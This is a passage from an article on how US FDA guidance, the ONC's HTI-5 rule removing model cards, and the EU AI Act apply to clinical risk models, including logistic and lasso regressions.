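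These recommendations are not binding, and they describe how software can stay outside device regulation. The invented surgical model would probably qualify if surgeons used it to plan operations. It resembles one of the FDA's examples, a tool that estimates mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for which the agency does not intend to enforce device rules. A tool that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to prompt immediate action, remains a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), puts software that raises a sepsis alert in the same category because it gives a specific diagnostic output and clinicians have too little time to review it. The type of model makes no difference, so a lasso and a neural network that raise the same alert are both devices.

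A list of inputs would have shown the race variable in the kidney equation and the antibiotics in the sepsis model. For the pneumonia model, the list would have included "history of asthma", which any doctor would expect to see, but would not have shown that its sign was negative.

A second US rule is about to become weaker. Since January 2025, certified health record software with a predictive tool has had to make 31 facts about the tool available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises them as including who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its training data, its limits and how well it performs. Coefficients are not on that list. The rule covered tools that had learned relationships from training data, including fitted regressions.

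The health department's technology office, ONC, proposed removing these "model cards" along with 34 of its 60 certification criteria. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reported that the final rule of October 2026 removed only 14 criteria, but also removed the model cards. Most changes take effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after publication, and the rest on 1 January 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). Hospitals will then have to ask vendors for the information in the model cards.

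### Whether the EU AI Act covers a regression

The EU's AI Act applies only to an "AI system", which must infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions. Whether a logistic regression does this is disputed. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods", and simple prediction systems whose performance a basic statistical learning rule can achieve. But they count supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, as an AI technique, and fitting a lasso to records of which patients died is supervised learning.

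The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that a regression used to make decisions about people falls within the definition of an AI system, because the first exclusion covers only regression used for mathematical optimisation. It also argues that neither a method's age nor its performance should affect whether it counts as one.

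This reading is more convincing for a clinical risk model because the Commission's examples of simple prediction are trivial, such as always forecasting the historical average. If logistic regression counted as a basic learning rule, the exclusion would also exempt any neural network that performs no better than a regression, which could be a large share of those trained on ordinary clinical records. Still, the wording gives a developer room to argue that a three-predictor lasso is exempt. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, refer to the 2025 text for the definition.

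If a regression is an AI system, the Act's main duties apply only when it is high-risk. Medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an independent body has to assess it before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that AI medical devices remain high-risk after this year's amendments. Developers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and must supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and human oversight. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe any features that help to explain the output, but a developer could comply without disclosing the model's coefficients.

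The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems. The list includes emergency triage but not medical devices as such, so a surgical patient could not generally rely on this right. None of the high-risk duties is in force yet, because the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A regression that turns out to be exempt would still have to meet the EU's medical device rules, which apply to software regardless of its method.
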